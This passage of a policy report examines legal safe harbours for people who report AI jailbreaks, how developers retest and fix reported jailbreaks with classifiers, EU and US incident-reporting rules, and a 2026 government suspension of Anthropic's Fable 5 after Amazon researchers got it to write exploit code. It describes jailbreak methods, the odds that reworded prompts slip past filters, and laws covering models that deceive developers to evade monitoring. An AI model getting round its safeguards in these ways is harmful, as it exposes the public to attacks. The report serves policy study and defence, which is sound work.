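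Fear may also deter some kinds of researchers more than others. An academic who needs an API account for their other work has more to lose than a hobbyist who can switch to another model. If Maillart and colleagues are right that searchers complement one another, losing the cautious ones leaves gaps that more work by the others won't fill. For example, another programmer who tests a model in English can't easily replace a linguist who tests it in Yoruba.

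Fear can also keep a flaw from being fixed after it's found. Participants in the 2024 discussions described researchers who showed sensitive findings only to close contacts, or delayed publishing them, because they didn't know what the company would tolerate. This is probably the easiest loss to prevent, since the research already exists.

### Would a promise be enough?

A promise that depends on the company's own opinion of the researcher does little to reassure someone whose findings may embarrass the company. Anthropic's phrase is "in our sole determination", and Meta had a similar clause in 2024. Although the company has to make an initial judgement because it decides whether to sue, it could agree to a standard that a court or an independent reviewer could apply, such as the 2025 paper's requirement for evidence that the researcher broke the rules.

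Other conditions weaken these promises. Anthropic requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws, although researchers want a safe harbour partly because the law is uncertain. Such clauses are often vague. Among policies that require legal compliance but don't mention AI, Piao and colleagues found that three-quarters named no specific law. Anthropic can also change its policy at any time. The old version still covers vulnerabilities that researchers have already disclosed, but Anthropic doesn't promise the same for research in progress.

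A company can't promise that other companies won't take legal action against a researcher. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, limits this problem in its own bounty by getting that commitment from another affected company before sharing even anonymous details of a report with it. A developer that received a report of a jailbreak affecting two rivals could do the same before warning them.

Prosecutors aren't bound either, but it is hard to convict someone of unauthorised access to a computer when its owner has publicly and clearly authorised that access. The owner's permission is irrelevant under laws against possessing certain images or documents, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide their own safe harbours for testing whether models produce illegal content.

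Official promises may still change how researchers behave. HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, credits the Justice Department's 2022 policy with giving security researchers the confidence to test, in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Her account is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured whether researchers report more flaws to an AI company after it adopts a safe harbour. HackerOne could measure this, because it knows when each programme adopted the safe harbour text and how many reports came in before and after.

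### Abusers who pose as researchers

A legal safe harbour does very little for abusers, because it protects only people who followed the rules. Longpre and colleagues stress that the company or a court decides whether it applies after the event, when they can examine what the person did. Someone who used a jailbreak to write ransomware and attacked a hospital with it could not gain protection by calling the attack research. Criminals also worry more about the police than about a lawsuit from an AI company.

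The rules of engagement have one gap, which is that they don't stop a person from keeping dangerous instructions obtained through a jailbreak. The gap exists because the rules come from software security, where the vendor can usually remove most of the danger by fixing the reported flaw. Someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon from a jailbroken model could report the jailbreak promptly, follow every rule and still have the instructions after the developer blocks the technique.

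A safe harbour for jailbreaks therefore needs a limit on how much dangerous material a researcher may extract. Anthropic's security rules already forbid exploiting a vulnerability further than necessary to prove it exists. If the same rule applied to jailbreaks, a researcher who stopped early might not be able to show how severe the finding is. For the most dangerous subjects, it would be safer to let the developer or a government institute complete the test.

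Technical safe harbours carry more risk. If a company exempted self-described researchers from account monitoring, abusers would claim to be researchers. An appeals process is safer because the monitoring stays in place. Suppose 500 suspended users appeal and 100 of them are real researchers. If reviewers restore 90% of the researchers' accounts and mistakenly restore 5% of the others, 90 researchers and 20 abusers get their accounts back, so abusers hold about 18% of the restored accounts.

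How much harm those 20 could do depends on what their accounts allow. If classifiers and monitoring still cover the accounts, the abusers can do no more than they could before they were suspended. They could do much more with accounts that had weaker safeguards, so a company should check people far more carefully before giving them that kind of access. The company also has to pay reviewers, and if it has millions of users, it might receive many thousands of appeals.

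### Vetted access and favouritism

Developers can avoid most of this difficulty by choosing their researchers in advance. OpenAI chooses the members of its red-teaming network from applicants, commissions their work and decides who does what. CyberScoop reports that some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's model safety bounty also requires researchers to apply.

Vetting lets a company give researchers access it could never give the public, such as to a model without its classifiers. But it also lets the company choose people who are unlikely to criticise it. Participants in the 2024 discussions had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programmes, and said that people without connections might never hear back. They offered no figures on who was accepted, and a backlog could explain some of the missing replies. Even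 so, a company that rejects people without giving reasons can't easily show that it is fair.

If universities and non-profits did the vetting, the company would have less influence over who got access, though it could still refuse to work with organisations that had criticised it. But an organisation that is accountable for any misuse of its keys would have reason to turn down applicants it doesn't know. The Melbourne lawyer who did well in Gray Swan's early contests, for example, might have struggled to find a university to vouch for them.

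A legal safe harbour avoids this problem because it depends on what people do rather than who they are. An appeals process can work the same way. Developers could offer both to every user and reserve vetting for people who need weaker safeguards or free computing time. Some abusers would still have ordinary accounts, but they can already get those by signing up.

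## How a report changes a model or a release decision

A safe harbour lets the hospital engineer send her report without facing a lawsuit, but doesn't oblige the developer to act on it. If the developer's staff accept that her jailbreak works, they have several possible remedies, most of which make the model less useful to people who have done nothing wrong. The law and companies' own safety rules leave them a lot of freedom to choose.

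### From the report to the retest

The staff first run her prompt on the version of the model she used, because a closely related version may respond differently. One refusal wouldn't prove her wrong, since the prompt worked in 14 of her 20 attempts, not all of them. But a prompt with that success rate fails three times in a row only about 3% of the time. After three straight refusals, the staff have reason to suspect that they are testing a different version or that a colleague has already changed the safeguards.

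Staff then rate the severity and search their logs for other accounts using the same technique. If attackers already have the technique, staff need a defense that works the same day. Under a non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy history page, staff who couldn't patch a jailbreak at once would change the model's prompting to reinforce its safety rules. They would also retrain the classifiers, test them against the new attack and realistic use, and refer borderline cases to human reviewers.

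A proper retest needs the engineer's own prompt, variations the staff did not use in training, and a large sample of ordinary programming requests. Without the ordinary requests, a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

The staff should also tell the engineer what they changed, since she is well placed to try again. Governments and other developers may need to know too. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It also announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It made no similar promise to keep the people who report jailbreaks informed. Rival developers may hear of a jailbreak through the government clearinghouse, which Anthropic said it would join.

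### Remedies and their costs

Closing an account takes little effort and stops that user at once, but the technique still works for everyone else. This response makes most sense against someone who is already causing harm, though a determined attacker can open another account. It may also cut off an honest researcher from a model they need for other work.

Adding rules to the model's standing instructions is also quick, but it may not help for long because a jailbreak already gets the model to disregard some of its rules.

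A classifier is separate from the model, so staff can replace it without changing how the model answers the requests it lets through. This makes it the usual fix for a hosted model. The main drawback is false positives, as with the classifier Anthropic added after the Amazon report.

Retraining the model can make it refuse requests that the classifiers miss. But retraining takes longer and may change unrelated behaviour, as in the experiment where models trained to sound warm made more errors. The staff therefore have to repeat many of their earlier tests, and software that customers built around the old version may work less well.

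Restricting access burdens particular professions. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Through a separate programme, life scientists whom the company has verified can use other Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Verification takes staff time, and a small laboratory may find it harder than a large drug company to prove that it is legitimate.

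A developer can also hold back its next model until the safeguards improve. Anthropic estimated that doing this for Fable 5's biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives another argument against delay. If careful developers pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one company, but every developer can use it as an excuse, and it is a weak reason not to spend two weeks fixing a known jailbreak.

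Withdrawing a model stops both the reported technique and every legitimate use. Fable 5's users lost access for nearly three weeks in June 2026, including those who had never asked it about security. Developers can't withdraw copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### One technique and the weakness behind it

A classifier learns from examples to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it is most reliable on requests that resemble those examples. Many jailbreaks work by putting a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. If the developer adds a reported prompt to the examples, the classifier will recognise that form, but it will still judge other unfamiliar forms badly, and there are many of them.

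Suppose the new classifier blocks her exact wording 99% of the time but rewordings only 70% of the time. An attacker who tries five independent rewordings has an 83% chance of getting at least one through. The 99% figure is accurate, but it is little use for predicting how often an attacker who rewrites prompts will succeed. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the Amazon technique also applies to the specific technique in the report, and the company gave no separate figure for variations.

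To address the weakness itself, the staff can train on a much wider range of disguises, or use a classifier that examines the model's internal activity as well as the text. If they can't recognise every disguised request for attack code, they can also block most requests close to the subject. Anthropic uses such a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary is minor.

When harmful requests are rare, widening a block can stop many harmless requests for each additional harmful one. For example, a company might receive a million requests a day about computer security, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the company widens the block to catch 99% of the harmful requests, and wrongly blocks 3% of the others, it will stop 99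 harmful requests and about 30,000 harmless ones. The wider block therefore stops more than 2,200 additional harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

Blocking some harmless requests may be worthwhile if it prevents help with a biological weapon, but not if it only prevents help with a phishing email. It also depends on what happens to blocked users, who lose much less if they get an answer from a slightly weaker model than if they get no answer.

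### Narrowing Fable 5's biology classifier

Pressure can also lead a developer to loosen its restrictions. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. On 7 August 2026, 59 days after the release, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks (switches to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5) by about 85% in its tests.

The company expected users to notice the change mainly in everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Doctors and nurses would also get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

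To make the change, the staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to allow and what to block, and described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules. The staff then generated training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research, which could be used for good or harm.

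Biology is a difficult subject for such rules because legitimate work can look dangerous. Anthropic points out that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A malicious person can describe a dangerous project in the same terms.

Making a classifier less strict reduces false positives but lets more harmful requests through. Training it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately can reduce false positives without this effect, and Anthropic describes taking this approach. However, it published no figures for how many harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction in false positives came from better accuracy and how much from letting more harmful requests through.

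Users' complaints probably influenced the update, but they don't fully explain it. Anthropic had expected biology users to be frustrated and had planned from the start to refine the classifier. In its announcement, the company asks for more feedback but doesn't say that complaints decided the timing. Complaints still help refine the classifier because they show which harmless requests it blocks.

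They had a clearer effect on another of Fable 5's safeguards. At launch, the model did not tell users when it limited its help with developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported the day after the release that Anthropic would make these limits visible. The company had estimated that the limits affected only about 0.03% of traffic, and had defended them as a way to avoid helping people who break its terms. It then apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

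Users notice at once when a classifier blocks their harmless requests, and many of them are paying customers who complain in public. A missed harmful request may produce no complaint, because the person who made it got what they wanted. Without outside researchers who look for these misses, a developer would hear mostly from people who want weaker safeguards.

### Fixes and silence in 2025 and 2026

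The published record for these two years is small and mixed. The table includes findings by contracted and government testers because developers describe the results of that work more often than they describe reports from strangers.

| Finding | Developer's response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT jailbreak sent to OpenAI through CERT, December 2024 | CERT listed the problem as mitigated | At most 45 days |
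| o3's ability to locate photographs, April 2025 | OpenAI defended the ability | Within days |
| Universal jailbreak sent to xAI, October 2025 | Automatic reply only | No other reply when the finder went public ten months later |
| AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, 2026 | OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one | Before the July release |
| Hidden limits in Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic agreed to make them visible | About one day after release |
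| Amazon's technique for Fable 5, June 2026 | New classifier | Within 18 days of the government's order |
| Excessive blocking of biology questions by Fable 5, June 2026 | Narrower classifier | 59 days after release |
| Trajectory Labs' 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1, 2026 | Anthropic concluded that its policy permitted the individual requests | Not published |

The times are not directly comparable because some run from a private report, some from a model's release and one from a government order. A short time is also weak evidence of a good fix, since a company can close a case quickly by blocking one prompt. The researcher who retested the Inception jailbreak on Claude says it worked again after Anthropic marked it as resolved.

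In each case where the developer made changes quickly, though, it was under pressure from someone other than the finder, such as a coordinator with a publication date, a government or many annoyed customers. The xAI report was an email from one person with no announced deadline, and it apparently changed nothing. Eight cases are far too few to establish a rule, but they fit the evidence that software vendors release patches sooner once a flaw is public.

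None of these cases shows an outside researcher's report delaying a later model. The AISI findings come closest, because OpenAI had to respond to them before launch. But AISI is a government body with privileged access, and OpenAI didn't report postponing the release.

Outside discoveries of dangerous capabilities have had even less visible effect on models and release decisions than jailbreak reports. OpenAI tightened its cybersecurity classification some months after the outside results for GPT-5, but it cited the scores of its own newer models.

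### What the companies' own rules require

Anthropic lists outside reports among several sources of information in its framework. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to use "red-teaming, bug bounties, and threat intelligence for continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". It also promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". An outsider could in principle show that Anthropic had broken this promise, but would have to demonstrate that the new classifiers take less effort to break than the initial ones. A single universal jailbreak wouldn't be enough, because one also defeated an early version of the initial classifiers in the public challenge of February 2025.

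In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, the framework's main text sets no deadline for responding to a jailbreak. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes its safeguards and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A jailbreak of a model already on sale seems to meet neither condition for this extra analysis.

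A weakened safeguard should appear in the next Risk Report, because the company has to discuss how effective its safeguards are and report noteworthy changes in its practices. The company also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. That applies to the narrower biology classifier as well as to any new block.

The framework's only statement about stopping a release is that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, and the company decides when to act on it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

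Earlier, stricter versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, so an outsider who showed that the safeguards were inadequate would also have shown that the company was breaking its own policy. Since February 2026, the company has treated its strictest safety standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to meet alone. After the same finding, Anthropic would now have something to explain but wouldn't necessarily have to stop.

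Under OpenAI's rules, an outside finding should matter most if it shows that a model the company rated below High belongs at High. In 2025, Google DeepMind recommended testing as hard as a motivated attacker would. That advice is meant to prevent such surprises, and doesn't commit the company to reopening a release decision after one.

### Reporting duties in law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents involving those models and report them to the European AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures (text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property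 or the environment (quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission, 2025). The engineer's jailbreak has led to none of these, so the developer needn't report it as an incident. The draft guidance won't help with borderline cases because it doesn't cover general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to monitor models after release and to assess their risks continuously. Signatories must also reassess their whole safety framework if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate. Examples of such grounds include near misses and safeguards that "have become or are likely to become materially less effective".

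A universal jailbreak would probably meet that description before it harmed anyone, while a minor one would not. The company makes this judgement itself. If it decides that its framework needs changing, it must update the framework without undue delay and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The Code doesn't set a deadline for fixing the jailbreak, and this clause doesn't require the company to inform the person who found the jailbreak.

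Under the Code, signatories also agree to decide whether to keep developing or offering a model based on whether its risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*). A sufficiently serious finding could therefore require a company to withdraw a model or add safeguards. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, obtaining access or ordering a recall.

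The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) focuses on much larger disasters. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm. They are stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic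 risk. It does not require harm, but it excludes deception that appears in a test designed to produce it, which is the kind of test many researchers use to look for deception.

In California, the engineer's jailbreak might not be reportable even if it led to real harm. Suppose a criminal uses it to write ransomware and runs the attack personally, and a patient dies. California's cyberattack rule covers models that act without meaningful human supervision, and one death is far below the threshold. In Europe, the death could count as a serious incident because the model's failure indirectly led to it.

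New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same four kinds of incident as California. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), this period starts as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new state office can add reporting requirements.

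| Rule | Main trigger | Deadline | Does it cover a flaw that has harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, incident reporting | Serious incident | Without undue delay | No |
| EU Code of Practice, framework review | Reason to think the safety framework is inadequate | Update without undue delay | Yes, if the effect on risk is material |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
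| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer |

Both state laws can still apply indirectly to a flaw that has caused no harm. They prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company that has received convincing evidence of a universal jailbreak in biology would find it harder to defend a later claim that its safeguards reliably stop such requests. A well-documented private report therefore has some legal weight, because it shows what the company knew and when.

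New York can also fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to follow their own published safety frameworks. But it may not be able to enforce Anthropic's promise to consider a pause, because that promise is in a voluntary policy that may not count as the published framework. Anthropic says this policy isn't designed to cover every legal obligation, and it publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law.

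Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to both states. The engineer could do so if she learned of a qualifying incident, but the states must review reports from developers and may choose whether to review hers.

### How far outside findings steer decisions

Developers and researchers both say that outside findings make models safer, and the public record supports this best for classifiers. Anthropic said it trained a classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report, and OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak that AISI found. There is much weaker evidence that outsiders influence whether and when a company releases a model. Fable 5's suspension is the obvious exception, but a government order forced it, and the company considered the jailbreak minor.

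Even when a fix follows a report, the company might have found the same flaw itself a month later. In that case, the researcher only made the fix happen sooner and perhaps prevented some misuse in the meantime. Outsiders can also underestimate a report's effect, because a developer may reject the report and then use its examples to train the next model without saying so.

Nobody outside the companies can estimate how often a report changes a model or a release decision, because the companies don't publish the reports they accept or reject. If a developer announces five fixes prompted by outsiders, it might have received six reports or 500. Six would suggest that the developer acts on most reports, but with 500 it would be impossible to tell whether it ignores valid reports or receives many bad ones.

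Some of this secrecy protects the public, since a list of rejected jailbreaks could include ones that still work. Anthropic withheld parts of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) partly because they could help attackers, but it also withheld proprietary information and preliminary analyses. Publishing counts of reports, acceptance rates and average repair times would reveal very little about how to attack a model.

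Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty can't fill the gap, since they may not disclose even a jailbreak that the company has fixed. But the terms let Anthropic use, share or publish everything participants submit, indefinitely, so it could release figures for the whole programme without asking any of them.

The new laws won't provide these figures either. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will begin publishing anonymised totals in 2027 and New York in 2028, but only for critical safety incidents, a category that excludes nearly all jailbreaks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also says it is unclear what consequences a company's report to California will have.

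Anthropic may publish more useful evidence. It wants its internal testers to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined, and it will have to compare what each group finds to know whether they have succeeded. The company plans to report on its progress, and if it includes the number of serious jailbreaks that outsiders found and its staff missed, readers will have a direct measure of what outside reports add.

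## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic took it offline for everyone that night. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. Parts of the story remain uncertain. Amazon appears not to have published its report, and the government did not make its order public, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted at the time. Most accounts of the calls behind the order come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute.

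### Strained relations before the release

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. They also clashed over access to the restricted Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials approved a list of 111 organisations for access, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

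The White House says it first threatened export controls around that time, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The National Security Agency was also pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report therefore reached officials who were already considering such controls, and a similar report about another company's model might have had less effect.

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times in advance and heard no objection.

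### From Amazon to the Treasury

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, began testing Fable 5 soon after its release. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Kahn (2026), writing for Fortune three days after the order, said it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic and why Amazon was testing the safeguards. If Herrera and Nolan are right, Anthropic learned of the jailbreak first, followed by White House officials on Thursday 11 June and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later that day.

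Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the government learned of the jailbreak almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

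Other accounts suggest the contact was more deliberate. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its findings, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon said publicly only that governments often seek its counsel on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. Its statement is slightly more consistent with a government request than with a chance remark, but doesn't confirm either.

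By all of these accounts, Anthropic had the report for at most two days before officials learned of it. Software researchers usually give a vendor far longer before they publish. But Amazon told the government, not the public, so its warning did not help attackers.

### The order of 12 June

The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same things.

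The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the administration's account on X, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. If the deadline really was 90 minutes, Anthropic had little choice about how to comply, because nobody can train and test a reliable classifier in that time.

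Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people in the United States and its own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for all customers.

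Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers use a hosted model remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

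### Negotiation and return

By Sunday, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington, but two days later the talks had stalled. The press reported that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Vassilev, who works for NIST, part of the Commerce Department, has proved that no developer can promise that.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Fable 5 remained blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government could approve each of its customers by name, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating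 access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

### What the jailbreak exposed

Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability management company Luta Security, to review the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. They also had to do several steps by hand.

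Anthropic's first account was more reassuring than its later one. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence at that point.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new.

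Amazon's researchers tested the technique on vulnerabilities they already knew about, so their report couldn't show what a jailbroken Fable 5 would do with code whose flaws nobody had found. Mythos-class models are unusual in their ability to find such flaws and to combine several vulnerabilities into a complete attack. To learn whether the technique unlocked these abilities, testers would need to give the same unfamiliar code to a jailbroken Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the weaker models, with equal time for each. The jailbreak would be trivial if Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, but Amazon's alarm would be justified if Fable 5 came close to Mythos 5. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no Mythos-level capabilities, but its published results cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

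Much of the argument between Anthropic and the government is about how to judge the jailbreak. Anthropic judged it by what it had produced. An administration official judged it by the capabilities behind the safeguards, telling Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they had not passed the bar set by Mythos.

### The new classifier and the government testers

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. As with Fable 5's other classifiers, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

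But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities and written the same exploit code. So on the tasks in Amazon's report, the classifier mostly sends an attacker to another model that can do them. The classifier improves security only if the technique could also have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, and Anthropic says the technique could not.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Given the 99% figure, she seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking the technique, at least in the form Amazon reported, but she was right that trying would make the model less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it didn't publish a rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down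 public model we’ve ever seen* had already described the launch version's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it had become more restrictive about code.

Anthropic reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This helps Anthropic because the old safeguards were in place when the department issued its order. However, this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

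In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Kessler pointed to CAISI when asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, according to S&P Global (2026). It is unclear whether CAISI had examined Amazon's findings before 12 June.

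### The case for the order and the case against it

Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason than the jailbreak. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The source didn't explain why they suspected this. Anthropic said the White House never raised it during their talks about the jailbreak.

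Sacks made the better argument for the order. Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and had called models of that class too dangerous for general release. It then sold one to the public with safeguards it admitted were imperfect. Sacks argued that a way past those safeguards was serious by Anthropic's own standard. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident, and that the order would never have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access. A voluntary pause of a few days would certainly have done Anthropic less harm than the suspension did.

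The order was still a poor response to a jailbreak. It would have let American criminals keep using the technique, and it also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already faced fewer safeguards and had less need for a jailbreak. Controls on foreign nationals make more sense as a response to suspected Chinese access. If that was the main worry, a new classifier for Fable 5 did little to address it.

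Anthropic objected that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Nobody has built a model that resists every narrow jailbreak. This supports the objection, but only if the standard covers every model, and in June officials applied it only to models at the level of Mythos and above. Other companies were approaching that level, however. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that by the end of the month OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed its full release.

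About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that defenders already used several other models for the same work, and that taking away their best tools was dangerous while China's models were improving quickly. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the jailbreak was. Moussouris is well qualified and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic had picked her as a reviewer. An unnamed source told Axios that choosing her had made matters worse because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat".

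Some critics objected mainly to the procedure. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, didn't have to approve the letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that major policy now came through private letters to individual companies. An executive order issued earlier that month had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Anthropic says the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but even people who agree can reasonably object to the procedure used here.

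### Scoring the Amazon report

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale appeared only after the controls had ended. The table's entries for the scale's four axes are estimates based on the public facts, since Anthropic appears not to have published a score.

| Axis | Anthropic's reading | A less favourable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models did the same work | Low or moderate, because the technique might also work on code that defeats weaker models |
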